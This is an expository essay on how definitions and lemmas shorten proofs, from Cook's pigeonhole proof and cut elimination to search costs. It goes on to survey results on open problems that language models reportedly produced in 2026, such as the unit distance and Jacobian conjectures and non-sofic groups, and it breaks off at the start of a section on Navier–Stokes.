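If we define B′ in the same way, we can derive it too. A and B cannot both be in hole 1 after the change. If they were, then at the start either A and B shared a hole, or one of them shared hole 1 with C, and the original clauses rule out both cases. So "not A′ or not B′" also follows, which contradicts A′ and B′ together. This reduces the problem of three pigeons and two holes to one of two pigeons and one hole.

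For larger numbers, let x(p, h) mean that pigeon p is in hole h, with pigeons numbered from 0 to n and holes from 1 to n. The definition becomes

x′(p, h) ↔ x(p, h) or (x(p, n) and x(n, h))

The new variables satisfy the same kind of clauses as the old ones, with one pigeon and one hole fewer, so the step can be repeated until a single hole is left. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, give the exact number of clauses this adds:

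n⁴/4 + 7n³/6 + n²/4 − 2n/3

The proof has 3,685 clauses for 10 holes and about 26 million for 100. Grosof and colleagues then shortened it with a second layer of definitions. Cook forbids two pigeons from sharing a hole by listing every pair of pigeons for every hole. Grosof and colleagues define variables that record whether a small group of pigeons has left a given hole empty, and chain these groups together. This reduces the leading term of the clause count to 5n³/2, and the proof for 100 holes to 2,456,527 clauses.

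They also ran two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, which on these formulas essentially search for resolution proofs. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially and were far longer than either handmade proof beyond 10 holes. But up to 7 holes, the shortest known proof came from CaDiCaL with no new definitions, after a program had trimmed the unnecessary steps. For 7 holes, Cook's proof takes 1,008 clauses, and much of that length comes from setting up the definitions.

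### How much depends on the rules

The pigeonhole principle has short proofs that don't use Cook's definition. They exist in Frege systems, where a line of a proof can be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not", rather than just a clause. Cook's proof could be moved into such a system by replacing every new variable with its definition, but the result would be far too long. Each variable refers to three from the stage before, so with 100 holes the last ones would expand into formulas with up to 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, variable occurrences. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, found different Frege proofs of polynomial size. A short proof may therefore exist without a definition even when expanding that definition in a known proof is impractical.

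*On the Comparative Complexity of Resolution and the Connection Method* (Bibel, 1988) gives short pigeonhole proofs in a method that introduces no new variables. The method can skip a subproblem that another one covers, which Bibel compares to a mathematician using a lemma more than once. Grosof and colleagues mention a newer system that also has short proofs without extra variables, and an automated tool finds them. In each case, the designers of the rules had already built in a way to avoid the repetition.

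It is harder to determine whether definitions shorten proofs much in a full Frege system. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlak (1998) listed as an open problem whether Frege systems are as powerful as the same systems with definitions added. He also pointed out that logicians could prove lower bounds only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. Haken's theorem, which belongs to the second group, proves that the right definition can make an exponential difference, but in a system much weaker than the mathematics people use.

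### Proofs without lemmas

A definition is seldom much use alone. People prove general facts about the thing it defines, then use those facts repeatedly. Formal logic allows this through a rule called cut, which lets one assert a conclusion after proving a lemma and proving the conclusion from that lemma. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that every proof in his system can be rewritten without cut. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov later showed how much longer this rewriting can make a proof.

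Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, gives a fairly simple version of the argument. Suppose 0 is reachable, and whenever a number is reachable, the next one is too. Without any lemmas, proving that 65,536 is reachable requires applying the second assumption 65,536 times.

Now call x a good exponent if y + 2ˣ is reachable whenever y is. Then 0 is a good exponent, because adding 2⁰ = 1 takes a single step. If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice adds 2ˣ⁺¹. Applying this sixteen times shows that 16 is a good exponent. Since 0 is reachable, so is 0 + 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which completes the proof.

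The trick can be applied to its own result. Good exponents behave just as reachable numbers did, in that 0 is one and each leads to the next. A second definition, built on "good exponent" in the way that "good exponent" was built on "reachable", therefore gets to 16 in 4 applications instead of 16. Each further level replaces a number by its logarithm. In the other direction, the numbers that such proofs can reach grow as

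1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, …

where each is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The last number shown has 19,729 digits, and reaching it takes only one more level than reaching 65,536. Without lemmas that contain quantifiers, such as the "every" in the definition of a good exponent, a proof needs a separate instance of the basic step for each number on the way.

Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) gives figures for a related family of formulas. The sixth formula has a 253-line proof that uses lemmas, but its resolution refutation takes at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses. Buss showed that the height of the tower of exponents can nearly match the number of nested layers of logical symbols in the lemmas, so removing each extra layer can add roughly one more exponential to the proof's length.

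Orevkov and Buss were writing about lemmas, which one could state in full every time without naming anything. The name "good exponent" matters less than the fact that somebody noticed the property was worth proving things about. The original question is only about taking steps and doesn't mention the property. Nobody does mathematics without lemmas, and the formulas were designed to make the gap as large as possible, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a number theorist would lose by giving up a particular definition. But it does show that we can't dismiss a definition as unimportant just because it proves nothing new.

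### The cost of searching

Finding a proof usually takes far more work than writing it down. If each step offers b choices and the proof takes d steps, there are bᵈ possible paths. Asvin G. gives the example of a ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step, which gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths. A computer that tried a billion paths a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

Concepts can reduce the number of paths in two ways. An implicit concept, such as the preferences a network acquires in training, reduces the number of choices worth trying at each step. If only 5 of the 100 choices look promising, and the right one is always among them, 5¹⁰ paths remain, fewer than ten million. An explicit concept can reduce the number of steps. If a new definition adds one choice at every step but makes a three-step proof possible, there are 101³ paths, or about a million.

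A definition that doesn't shorten the proof makes the search longer. One useless definition raises the number of possibilities from 100¹⁰ to 101¹⁰, or about 10%. A hundred raise it to 200¹⁰, and the search takes 1,024 times as long. A solver therefore can't just collect definitions in the hope that some will help, and mathematicians are right to be selective about them.

In this example, better preferences and a better definition do about equally well, which suits a model with strong trained preferences. They differ when the shortest proof in the old vocabulary is very long, because better preferences reduce the number of failed attempts but don't shorten the successful one.

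### Measuring a definition by description length

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object, is a natural candidate for a formula that scores definitions. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a definition f. Let W stand for what a solver already knows and Z for a solution. Then K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that prints Z when given W as input.

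The obvious objective for a single problem is to choose f so that

K(f) + K(Z|W, f)

is as small as possible. This adds the cost of stating the definition to the cost of stating the solution once the definition is available. Unfortunately, no definition can win by this score. Apart from a small overhead, the sum is never less than K(Z|W), because the shortest program for Z may already contain any definition that would help. It is much like conservativeness. The definition adds nothing that wasn't available before.

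With several problems the result changes, because the solver pays for the definition only once. For solutions Z₁ to Zₘ, the objective becomes

K(f) + K(Z₁|W, f) + … + K(Zₘ|W, f)

Suppose that the definition takes 300 symbols and that each of ten solutions takes 100 more. The solutions take 4,000 symbols in total if each one spells out the definition, but only 1,300 if they share it. This saving gives a rough measure of the difference between an auxiliary construction and a reusable concept. Library learning, in which a program turns repeated pieces of code into named functions, relies on much the same arithmetic.

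Neither quantity is computable in general. No program can return the length of the shortest description for every object, because a shorter program that is still running may eventually produce the object. Finding a short description gives an upper bound on that length, but there is no general way to be sure that no shorter one exists.

K also ignores running time, which is a more basic problem. A few lines of code would eventually print the gigantic resolution proof for 100 pigeonholes by working through every case in order. By this measure, that proof is about as simple as Cook's, although no computer could finish printing it. So proof length and description length are different measures, and a definition can improve one while leaving the other almost unchanged.

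Asvin G. makes a related criticism. He agrees that concepts which allow a short path to a solution also provide a short description of it. But he argues that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how a solver would find the shortest program, or whether a concept directs the search well. He would instead judge concepts by the information gained per unit of search effort. He also values what he calls generativity, meaning that the best concepts let people ask questions that nobody could easily have asked before. For example, the concept of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, let people ask how many colours the points need so that no two joined points match. That question doesn't help compress Euler's solution of the bridge problem, so the concept would get no credit for it under a score based on old solutions.

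He sketches a research programme for each of these aims. One would involve finding structures that recur in many proofs and turning them into definitions. The other, more ambitious, would involve designing new axiom systems and judging them by how much mathematics they make possible. He offers both as directions for research rather than working algorithms, and the second would require a way to estimate the value of theorems nobody has proved yet.

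### Finding the definition

In 1988, Bibel objected to extended resolution on the grounds that a short proof is only useful if someone can find it. Cook's proof was short, but Bibel knew of no way to find the new variables except an exhaustive search through the infinite space of possible formulas. Plain resolution allows finitely many moves at each point, but extended resolution allows infinitely many because one can always define another variable.

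This space is very large. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes there are 110 original variables. Cook's definitions all have the form "a or (b and c)", and there are 647,460 ways to fill that form with three different variables. The first stage of the proof needs 90 such definitions at once, one for each pairing of 10 pigeons with 9 holes. Even with the form fixed in advance, there are more than 10³⁸⁰ possible sets of 90. By this measure, finding the short proof looks much harder than solving the problem without it.

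Cook chose one rule that produces all 90 definitions. Suppose a program considers only rules that treat every pigeon and hole alike and refer just to pigeon p, hole h, the last pigeon and the last hole. That leaves four variables to put in the three places, so there are only 12 possible rules, and a laptop could test them all quickly. But most of Cook's idea lies in deciding to look for a uniform rule that removes the last pigeon and the last hole, so a programmer who builds that family of rules into the program has already supplied much of the concept.

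A solver that finds a good definition quickly should be judged partly by whether it searched a large space of possible definitions or started in a small one that people had prepared, through a program's rules or the examples in its training text. Programs designed to invent mathematics also have countless possible definitions available, and use measures of interestingness to decide which to explore.

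### Doing without the concept

A fast searcher may not need the definition at all. This is true of the pigeonhole problems with up to 7 holes, and of the chessboard. A program can fill the board row by row and record only which squares of the next row already have a domino sticking into them. There are at most 2⁸, or 256, such patterns for each row, so the program can establish that no arrangement works by examining only about 2,000 situations, without using the colours. The programmer's choice of what to record is a useful idea, but it is a standard one that applies to many kinds of puzzles.

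On a board of 100 by 100 squares with the same two corners missing, each row could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. The row-by-row program would take too long to be practical, while the colouring argument takes no longer than before.

Even if proving that a large board can't be covered requires some concept, it doesn't have to be colouring. The mathematician Shmuel Winograd found a proof that counts the vertical dominoes crossing from each row to the next. The first row has 7 squares, and horizontal dominoes cover them in pairs, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must cross into the second row. The second row has 8 squares, and an odd number of them are now covered, so an odd number must again cross into the third. The same holds at all seven boundaries, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd number. By the same argument, the number of horizontal dominoes is odd. The total would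 therefore have to be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

The claim that a problem depends on forming a concept is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the permitted rules and the number of steps a solver can take. A problem depends on a given definition, for a particular solver, if the solver can finish within that limit with the definition but not without it. If nobody supplies the definition, the steps needed to discover it also count towards the limit. People have small working memories and calculate slowly, so they need an idea such as colouring to solve the 8 by 8 board problem, but a computer doesn't.

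More computing power moves this boundary only a little. If the work doubles with every extra pigeonhole, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more holes in the same time. Whenever the work without a definition grows exponentially, some problems will be too large for any real solver without a better method. This limit matters in practice only if the problems people care about are that large.

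Many important proofs have combined ideas with computation. Asvin G. describes Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 configurations, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them. A simplified proof in 1997 needed only 633 configurations. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes uses a general argument for large numbers and computation for those below about 10²⁷. With much less computing power, both proofs would have needed further ideas.

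For most theorems, nobody knows whether a new concept was necessary. Pudlak wrote that the ideal result would show that a theorem such as the four colour theorem has no short proof in some reasonable theory, and he called this a very distant goal. Without such a result, the main evidence that a famous problem required a new concept is how long able people failed to solve it with the concepts they had. This evidence is weaker because it only shows what people couldn't do with the amount of work available to them, and a model may be able to do much more.

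## Counterexamples, constructions and proofs found by language models in 2026

Between April and November 2026, language models settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Mathematicians quickly analysed many of the proofs, so one can often tell which idea was decisive, where it came from and whether anyone has used it since. Some of these ideas are a single well-chosen object. At least one has become a method that people use in several fields.

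### An unstated link between numbers and probability

In April, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician with no formal training, gave ChatGPT Erdős problem 1196, which Paul Erdős posed in 1966. It concerns primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem began by rephrasing it in terms of probability. ChatGPT's proof kept the problem in terms of whole numbers, and its strategy surprised specialists. Terence Tao pointed out that the proof still implicitly linked numbers with probability.

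An example much simpler than the model's proof shows how arithmetic can do this. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. Dividing by log 12 gives 0.28 + 0.28 + 0.44 = 1, so these numbers can serve as the chances of dividing 12 by its first 2, its second 2 or its 3. Repeating the random division produces a path such as 12, 6, 3, 1. Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so a path contains at most one member of a primitive set, and the chances of reaching each member add up to at most 1. One could prove this inequality by manipulating logarithms, without mentioning chance.

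Price chose the problem. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement, and the proof took less than a page. The link with probability is an implicit concept, used in the proof as an auxiliary construction. To make it a reusable concept, someone would need to state it in general terms and apply it to another problem.

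### Half a geometric series

In May, the mathematician Timothy Gowers published *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), an account of giving a newer model open questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sumsets. A sumset contains every total made by adding two numbers from a set, where a number may be added to itself. The set {1, 2, 3} gives five different totals and {1, 2, 4} gives six. Nathanson had shown that sets of k whole numbers no larger than 2ᵏ − 1 can produce every possible count of totals, and had asked whether a smaller limit would be enough.

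ChatGPT took 17 minutes to lower the limit from exponential to quadratic in k, which is the best possible growth. It replaced the powers of 2 in the construction with a well-known, more compact set. Such replacements are a known method, although Gowers remarks that this one only becomes obvious once one describes Nathanson's argument differently.

Gowers then asked about totals of h numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already worked out which counts are possible when k is large, using series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, whose terms grow exponentially. Such a series is useful because it contains many relations in which four times one term equals another, and few other short relations. ChatGPT built a set from numbers u₁, u₂, …, uᵣ that have no short relations, together with their multiples 4u₁, 4u₂, …, 4uᵣ. This set has about half as many of the useful relations as a series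 of the same length, but its numbers grow only polynomially.

Rajagopal called the idea original and clever, and said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. The model found it in less than an hour. Gowers said he had no mathematical input himself, but Rajagopal's was large. His paper supplied the framework and the list of properties the set needed, and he had asked, through Gowers, whether smaller sets with those properties existed. The model's contribution is a good example of an auxiliary construction.

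### The unit distance conjecture

Later that month an internal OpenAI model disproved a far better-known conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős used a square grid to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but eventually falls below n to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could reach such a power, but the model proved that some arrangements do.

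To see how Erdős's grid works, treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i² = −1. Some primes then split into two factors, such as

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i, 8 − i, 8 + i or 4 − 7i, all at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, so a large grid contains many pairs of points separated by the same distance. Shrinking the grid makes that distance one unit. But each further prime also lengthens the original distance, so the grid needs more points.

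OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. A number field of degree D is a system in which each number takes D fractions to write down. For example, the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3 form a field of degree 4. What's new's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on Tao's blog, gives a rough calculation of the effect. Suppose one uses t primes, each of size about T, and each splits into D factors, which form D/2 pairs. There are then 2^(Dt/2) ways to choose a factor from every pair, while the set needs about n = T^(Dt/2) points. The number of unit distances is therefore roughly

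n × 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2/log T)

Erdős kept D fixed, so he had to use more and larger primes as n grew, and the exponent fell towards 1. If T stays fixed while D grows, the exponent stays above 1 by a constant. Keeping a single complex coordinate of each point then gives points in the plane and preserves the unit distances.

Numbers in these larger systems can factorise in more than one way, which could cancel the gain. The model controlled this with towers of number fields based on work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s.

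People at OpenAI ran the model and checked the result. According to Computational Complexity, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version with individual comments. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) state in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation using OpenAI's coding agent. People also simplified the proof; Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough, where the model had used many.

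They identify the new ingredient as letting the number field's degree grow without limit. Sawin explains why specialists had little reason to try this. Enlarging the grid over any fixed number field gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" in which it is hard to keep one's intuition.

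The nine disagree somewhat about how original the idea was. Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and regrets that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in the time the nine spent studying this one, but that without the model nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. She already knew the answer when she made this judgement, and it concerns the choice of direction, which can be a large part of solving a problem.

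The model's reasoning might help settle how it made that choice. According to Shankar, most of that reasoning was a search for a counterexample, in which the model quickly tried a vast range of ideas until it found the crucial one. But OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a rewritten summary, so it is weak evidence of the order of the model's steps or of what it discarded.

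### How the construction became a method

Other mathematicians began using number fields of growing degree within days. OpenAI's result led Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) to revisit another old question in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. The numbers 1 to n have few different pairwise sums but many different products, and the reverse is true of the powers of 2. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi expected every set of n numbers to have nearly n² different sums or nearly n² different products. Bloom and colleagues constructed sets of real numbers with fewer than n^(2 − c) of each, for a fixed c above zero. The original question about whole numbers remains open, because their method needs fields of ever higher degree.

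They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and credit it with one short lemma, but the main ideas were their own. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes how an agent built on the same model also disproved the conjecture in July, with a person checking the proofs.

The method acquired a name in June. Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, calls the use of more and more primes horizontal amplification, and the use of fields of higher and higher degree vertical amplification. His own application concerns how few values a polynomial can take on a large set. Consider

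7(x + y) + (x − y)²

When the values are divided by 7, the first part leaves no remainder and the second leaves the same remainder as a square, which can only be 0, 1, 2 or 4. The values therefore have at most four of the seven possible remainders. In a field of degree d where 7 splits completely, the same restriction applies d times independently, so the permitted fraction falls to (4/7)ᵈ. With suitable primes in place of 7, this reduction is large enough to disprove a conjecture of György Elekes. Pohoata states that all the mathematical ideas in the paper are human, and he presents the approach as a general method for other problems.

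By November, Cairo, Fenves and colleagues (2026) had used the same method to disprove a conjecture about waves, in *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces*. The conjecture limits how strongly certain waves can concentrate on a region, in terms of how much of the region lies along any straight line. They started with a small configuration that exceeds the proposed limit by a constant factor. Combining k copies makes the gain grow exponentially, but the combined configuration has far too many dimensions. To reduce them, they used the integers of a number field of degree k, which provide a grid in k dimensions that can be projected onto a line while preserving the sums and products the argument needs.

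In May the growing number fields were an auxiliary construction for a single problem. People have since applied them to questions about sums, polynomials and waves, so they are now part of a reusable concept. The model supplied the decisive example, and Pohoata named the concept and described when it works.

Alon and colleagues point out that researchers had already used such towers of fields to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Those problems are naturally high-dimensional, whereas the points in Erdős's problem lie in a plane. Some of the credit for the later successes therefore belongs to an old technique that had gone unnoticed in this area. *What's new* describes an intermediate construction, which somebody later obtained with Anthropic's model Mythos, and suggests that people or machines could have found it first and then refined it.

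### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July a model produced a polynomial map that anyone could check, though few people could explain it. Such a map sends a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volumes near each point, and the map can be undone locally wherever the determinant isn't zero. Under the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map. This would mean that no two points land in the same place.

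*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes out the counterexample:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

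The human contribution is harder to determine. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the map on social media after using Claude Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) adds that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model with work leading to the map. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not tell how Alpöge had arrived at the map, and set out to find a route that needed only elementary mathematics and no AI (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

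Several people, including Tao on his blog What's new, looked for the geometry behind the formulas. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits Andy Jiang with finding a geometric description, also using AI, one day after the announcement. David Speyer's version followed on 23 July. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, summarises it as a map that sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao also constructs new counterexamples in higher dimensions that are not just Alpöge's in another form.

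Alpöge's map also refutes other statements. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) turns a slightly altered version of the map into a counterexample to another conjecture about polynomials, already known to be equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture across all dimensions. Any counterexample can be reused as a result in this way if other conjectures depend on the same claim, and no one needs to understand how the map works to do so. The map itself is therefore an auxiliary construction. The tangent-line description is the better candidate for a reusable concept because it led Gao to examples that the original formulas did not contain. It came after the counterexample, from people and further use of AI.

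### A criterion for groups that are not sofic

On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. An internal version of its next major model, Astra, produced the solutions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. The manuscripts total 249 pages, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the main result is a group that is not sofic.

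A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are sofic because adding 3 can correspond to moving every card in a very large deck three places round. Nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed.

Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, traces the proof to one criterion. The criterion applies to an infinite group G that has property (T), a strong form of rigidity, and contains a smaller infinite group Γ with the same property. Γ and a few further elements generate G, and conjugation by each of those elements maps Γ into itself. G also contains a group J whose members commute with those of Γ and which shares only the identity with Γ. Conjugation by one of the further elements maps J into Γ. Under these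 conditions, if G is sofic, then finite groups can reproduce every finite part of J's multiplication table exactly.

The model then chose a J for which this is impossible, an infinite group called Thompson's group V. A finite list of equations defines V, so a finite group that reproduced enough of its table would have to be a simplified image of V. But V is simple, so its only finite image is the trivial group. G therefore can't be sofic.

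Fournier-Facio kept the criterion and replaced everything else with tools he already knew, to find out which part of the argument mattered. This gave a different non-sofic group, so he concluded that the criterion was the key novelty. It builds on work by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, and he thinks experts who knew that work could probably have proved it, though they might not have thought of stating it. Kun and Thom's theorem has countless possible stronger versions, many of them false or useless, and a model has the time to "throw things at the wall and see what sticks". OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but withdrew that claim two days later.

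Choosing a lemma is close to forming a concept, as the proof about good exponents showed. Here the useful step was recognizing that a particular arrangement of Γ, J and G was worth stating a theorem about. Others soon used the resulting criterion. Fournier-Facio posted his group on the day of the announcement, and within a week Kun and Thom had built a more robust family of examples. Their examples also showed that soficity is strictly stronger than a property that mathematicians had not been able to distinguish from it.

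Several later papers widened the range of examples. *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) builds on a different OpenAI construction, and *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) draws on the resulting groups. The criterion therefore counts as a reusable concept, but a narrow one so far, because all its known uses concern which groups are sofic.

### Colouring without triangles

Another of the ten results concerns a colouring problem. Every pair among N points is joined by a line, and each line has one of k colours. The problem is to find the smallest N for which every colouring contains a triangle with all its sides the same colour. With two colours the answer is 6. Five points are not enough, because colouring the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue avoids such a triangle.

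This extends to more colours by repeatedly replacing each point with a copy of the whole pentagon in two new colours. The result is 25 points with four colours, 125 with six, and 5^(k/2) with k colours when k is even, so each extra colour multiplies the number of points by about 2.2 on average. Before August, mathematicians had increased this multiplier but could not prove that it grows without limit.

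OpenAI's model found a recursion for which it does. Steiner (2026), in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential*, gives the new lower bound as

k^(k/3 − o(k))

where o(k) stands for a term that becomes negligible compared with k. The multiplier is now roughly the cube root of the number of colours.

A triangle is the shortest odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Steiner modified the model's construction so that it avoids single-coloured odd cycles up to any chosen length. *Locally bipartite subgraphs via multicolor Ramsey numbers* (2026) reuses the key auxiliary results from OpenAI's proof and explains where the extension needed a new idea. The recursion has therefore been used beyond its original problem, but only on a closely related one, so it falls near the boundary between an auxiliary construction and a reusable concept.

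### One new trick, and an exponent of 9/4

In July, an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that every finite network without a bridge has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. A bridge is a link whose removal would cut off part of the network, and no loop can contain one. The edges of a cube form a network without bridges. Each edge borders two faces, so the loops around the six faces together use every edge exactly twice.

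Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, describes the proof as short and based on prior work plus one new, essential trick. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formalisation of the full argument in 5,713 lines of Lean that depends directly on two earlier results. The human contribution is unusually visible because OpenAI published the two-page prompt, which set independent agents to try different approaches in parallel and other agents to look for mistakes. Boldt thinks experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls must have written it. People organised the search, and the model supplied the trick. The trick is an auxiliary construction until somebody uses it on another problem.

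OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication in October and November raises the same question on a larger scale. Multiplying two 2 by 2 grids of numbers in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method repeatedly reduces the work for n by n grids from about n³ steps to about n^2.81. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October and a proof in November that no method can do better.

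Outside researchers have re-proved the October result, which suggests that they understand the method. Using it on a different problem would be better evidence of a reusable concept. The November result may be more likely to contain such a concept, because proving a lower bound requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

None of these results introduced a conceptual framework. In May, François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company AxiomMath, told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". The results from the following months don't contradict his claim, but they are a poor test of it. Each answered a question people had already posed, so a model could succeed without building a theory.

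### First Proof

Announcements of solved problems also leave out the failures. Willison (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Epoch AI argues that a fixed list of problems, with results reported for all of them, gives better evidence of what models can do.

First Proof, a project by 11 researchers, came closer to this standard. In February 2026 its members took ten lemmas from papers they had written but not yet released, so no model could have found the proofs online. They gave everyone a week to try them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports the results:

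| System | Lemmas apparently proved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Best public models, in the team's own tests | 2 |
| Public models, including groups that linked several together | 3 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 5 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |

The two companies' systems solved different problems, and together they at least partly solved about eight. Aletheia's developers said that nobody had helped it, but the organisers could not check such claims. The gap between public and company systems might therefore be due to stronger models, better ways of running them or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Daniel Litt, who was not involved, was impressed by the scores but said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

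The second round, in June, removed much of this uncertainty. According to Boldt, four systems worked on ten new problems without human help, independent experts judged the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers published all the prompts. Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution. Several referees complained that the models explained routine steps at exhausting length and hurried over the new and interesting ones, which makes any concept in a proof harder to find.

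Both rounds tested whether a model could prove a given statement. The researchers had already chosen the definitions, decided which lemmas their papers needed and established the answers. A model could therefore score ten out of ten without showing that it can choose a lemma worth proving. Fournier-Facio considered such a choice the main novelty in the proof about non-sofic groups.

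## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis proofs

The hardest test of François Charton's doubts about theory building comes from problems that mathematicians expected to require new theory. The Riemann hypothesis was the best known of these. As Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably take a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October Tao still thought it needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. About five weeks later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it. OpenAI's agents had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. How far these proofs count as evidence of concept formation depends on which ideas made them possible and who had those ideas.

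### A fluid that becomes infinitely fast

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇·u = 0

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. On the right, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is an outside force such as gravity or a propeller. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. Suppose the initial motion and the force are both smooth, meaning that they can be differentiated any number of times. Can the speed still become infinite somewhere within a finite time? Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity.

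The problem would be trivial without the condition on the force. One could write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast, put it into the equation and solve for the force f. But that force would usually become infinite too, so the infinite speed would be no surprise. The challenge is to find a flow that becomes infinitely fast while the force stays finite.

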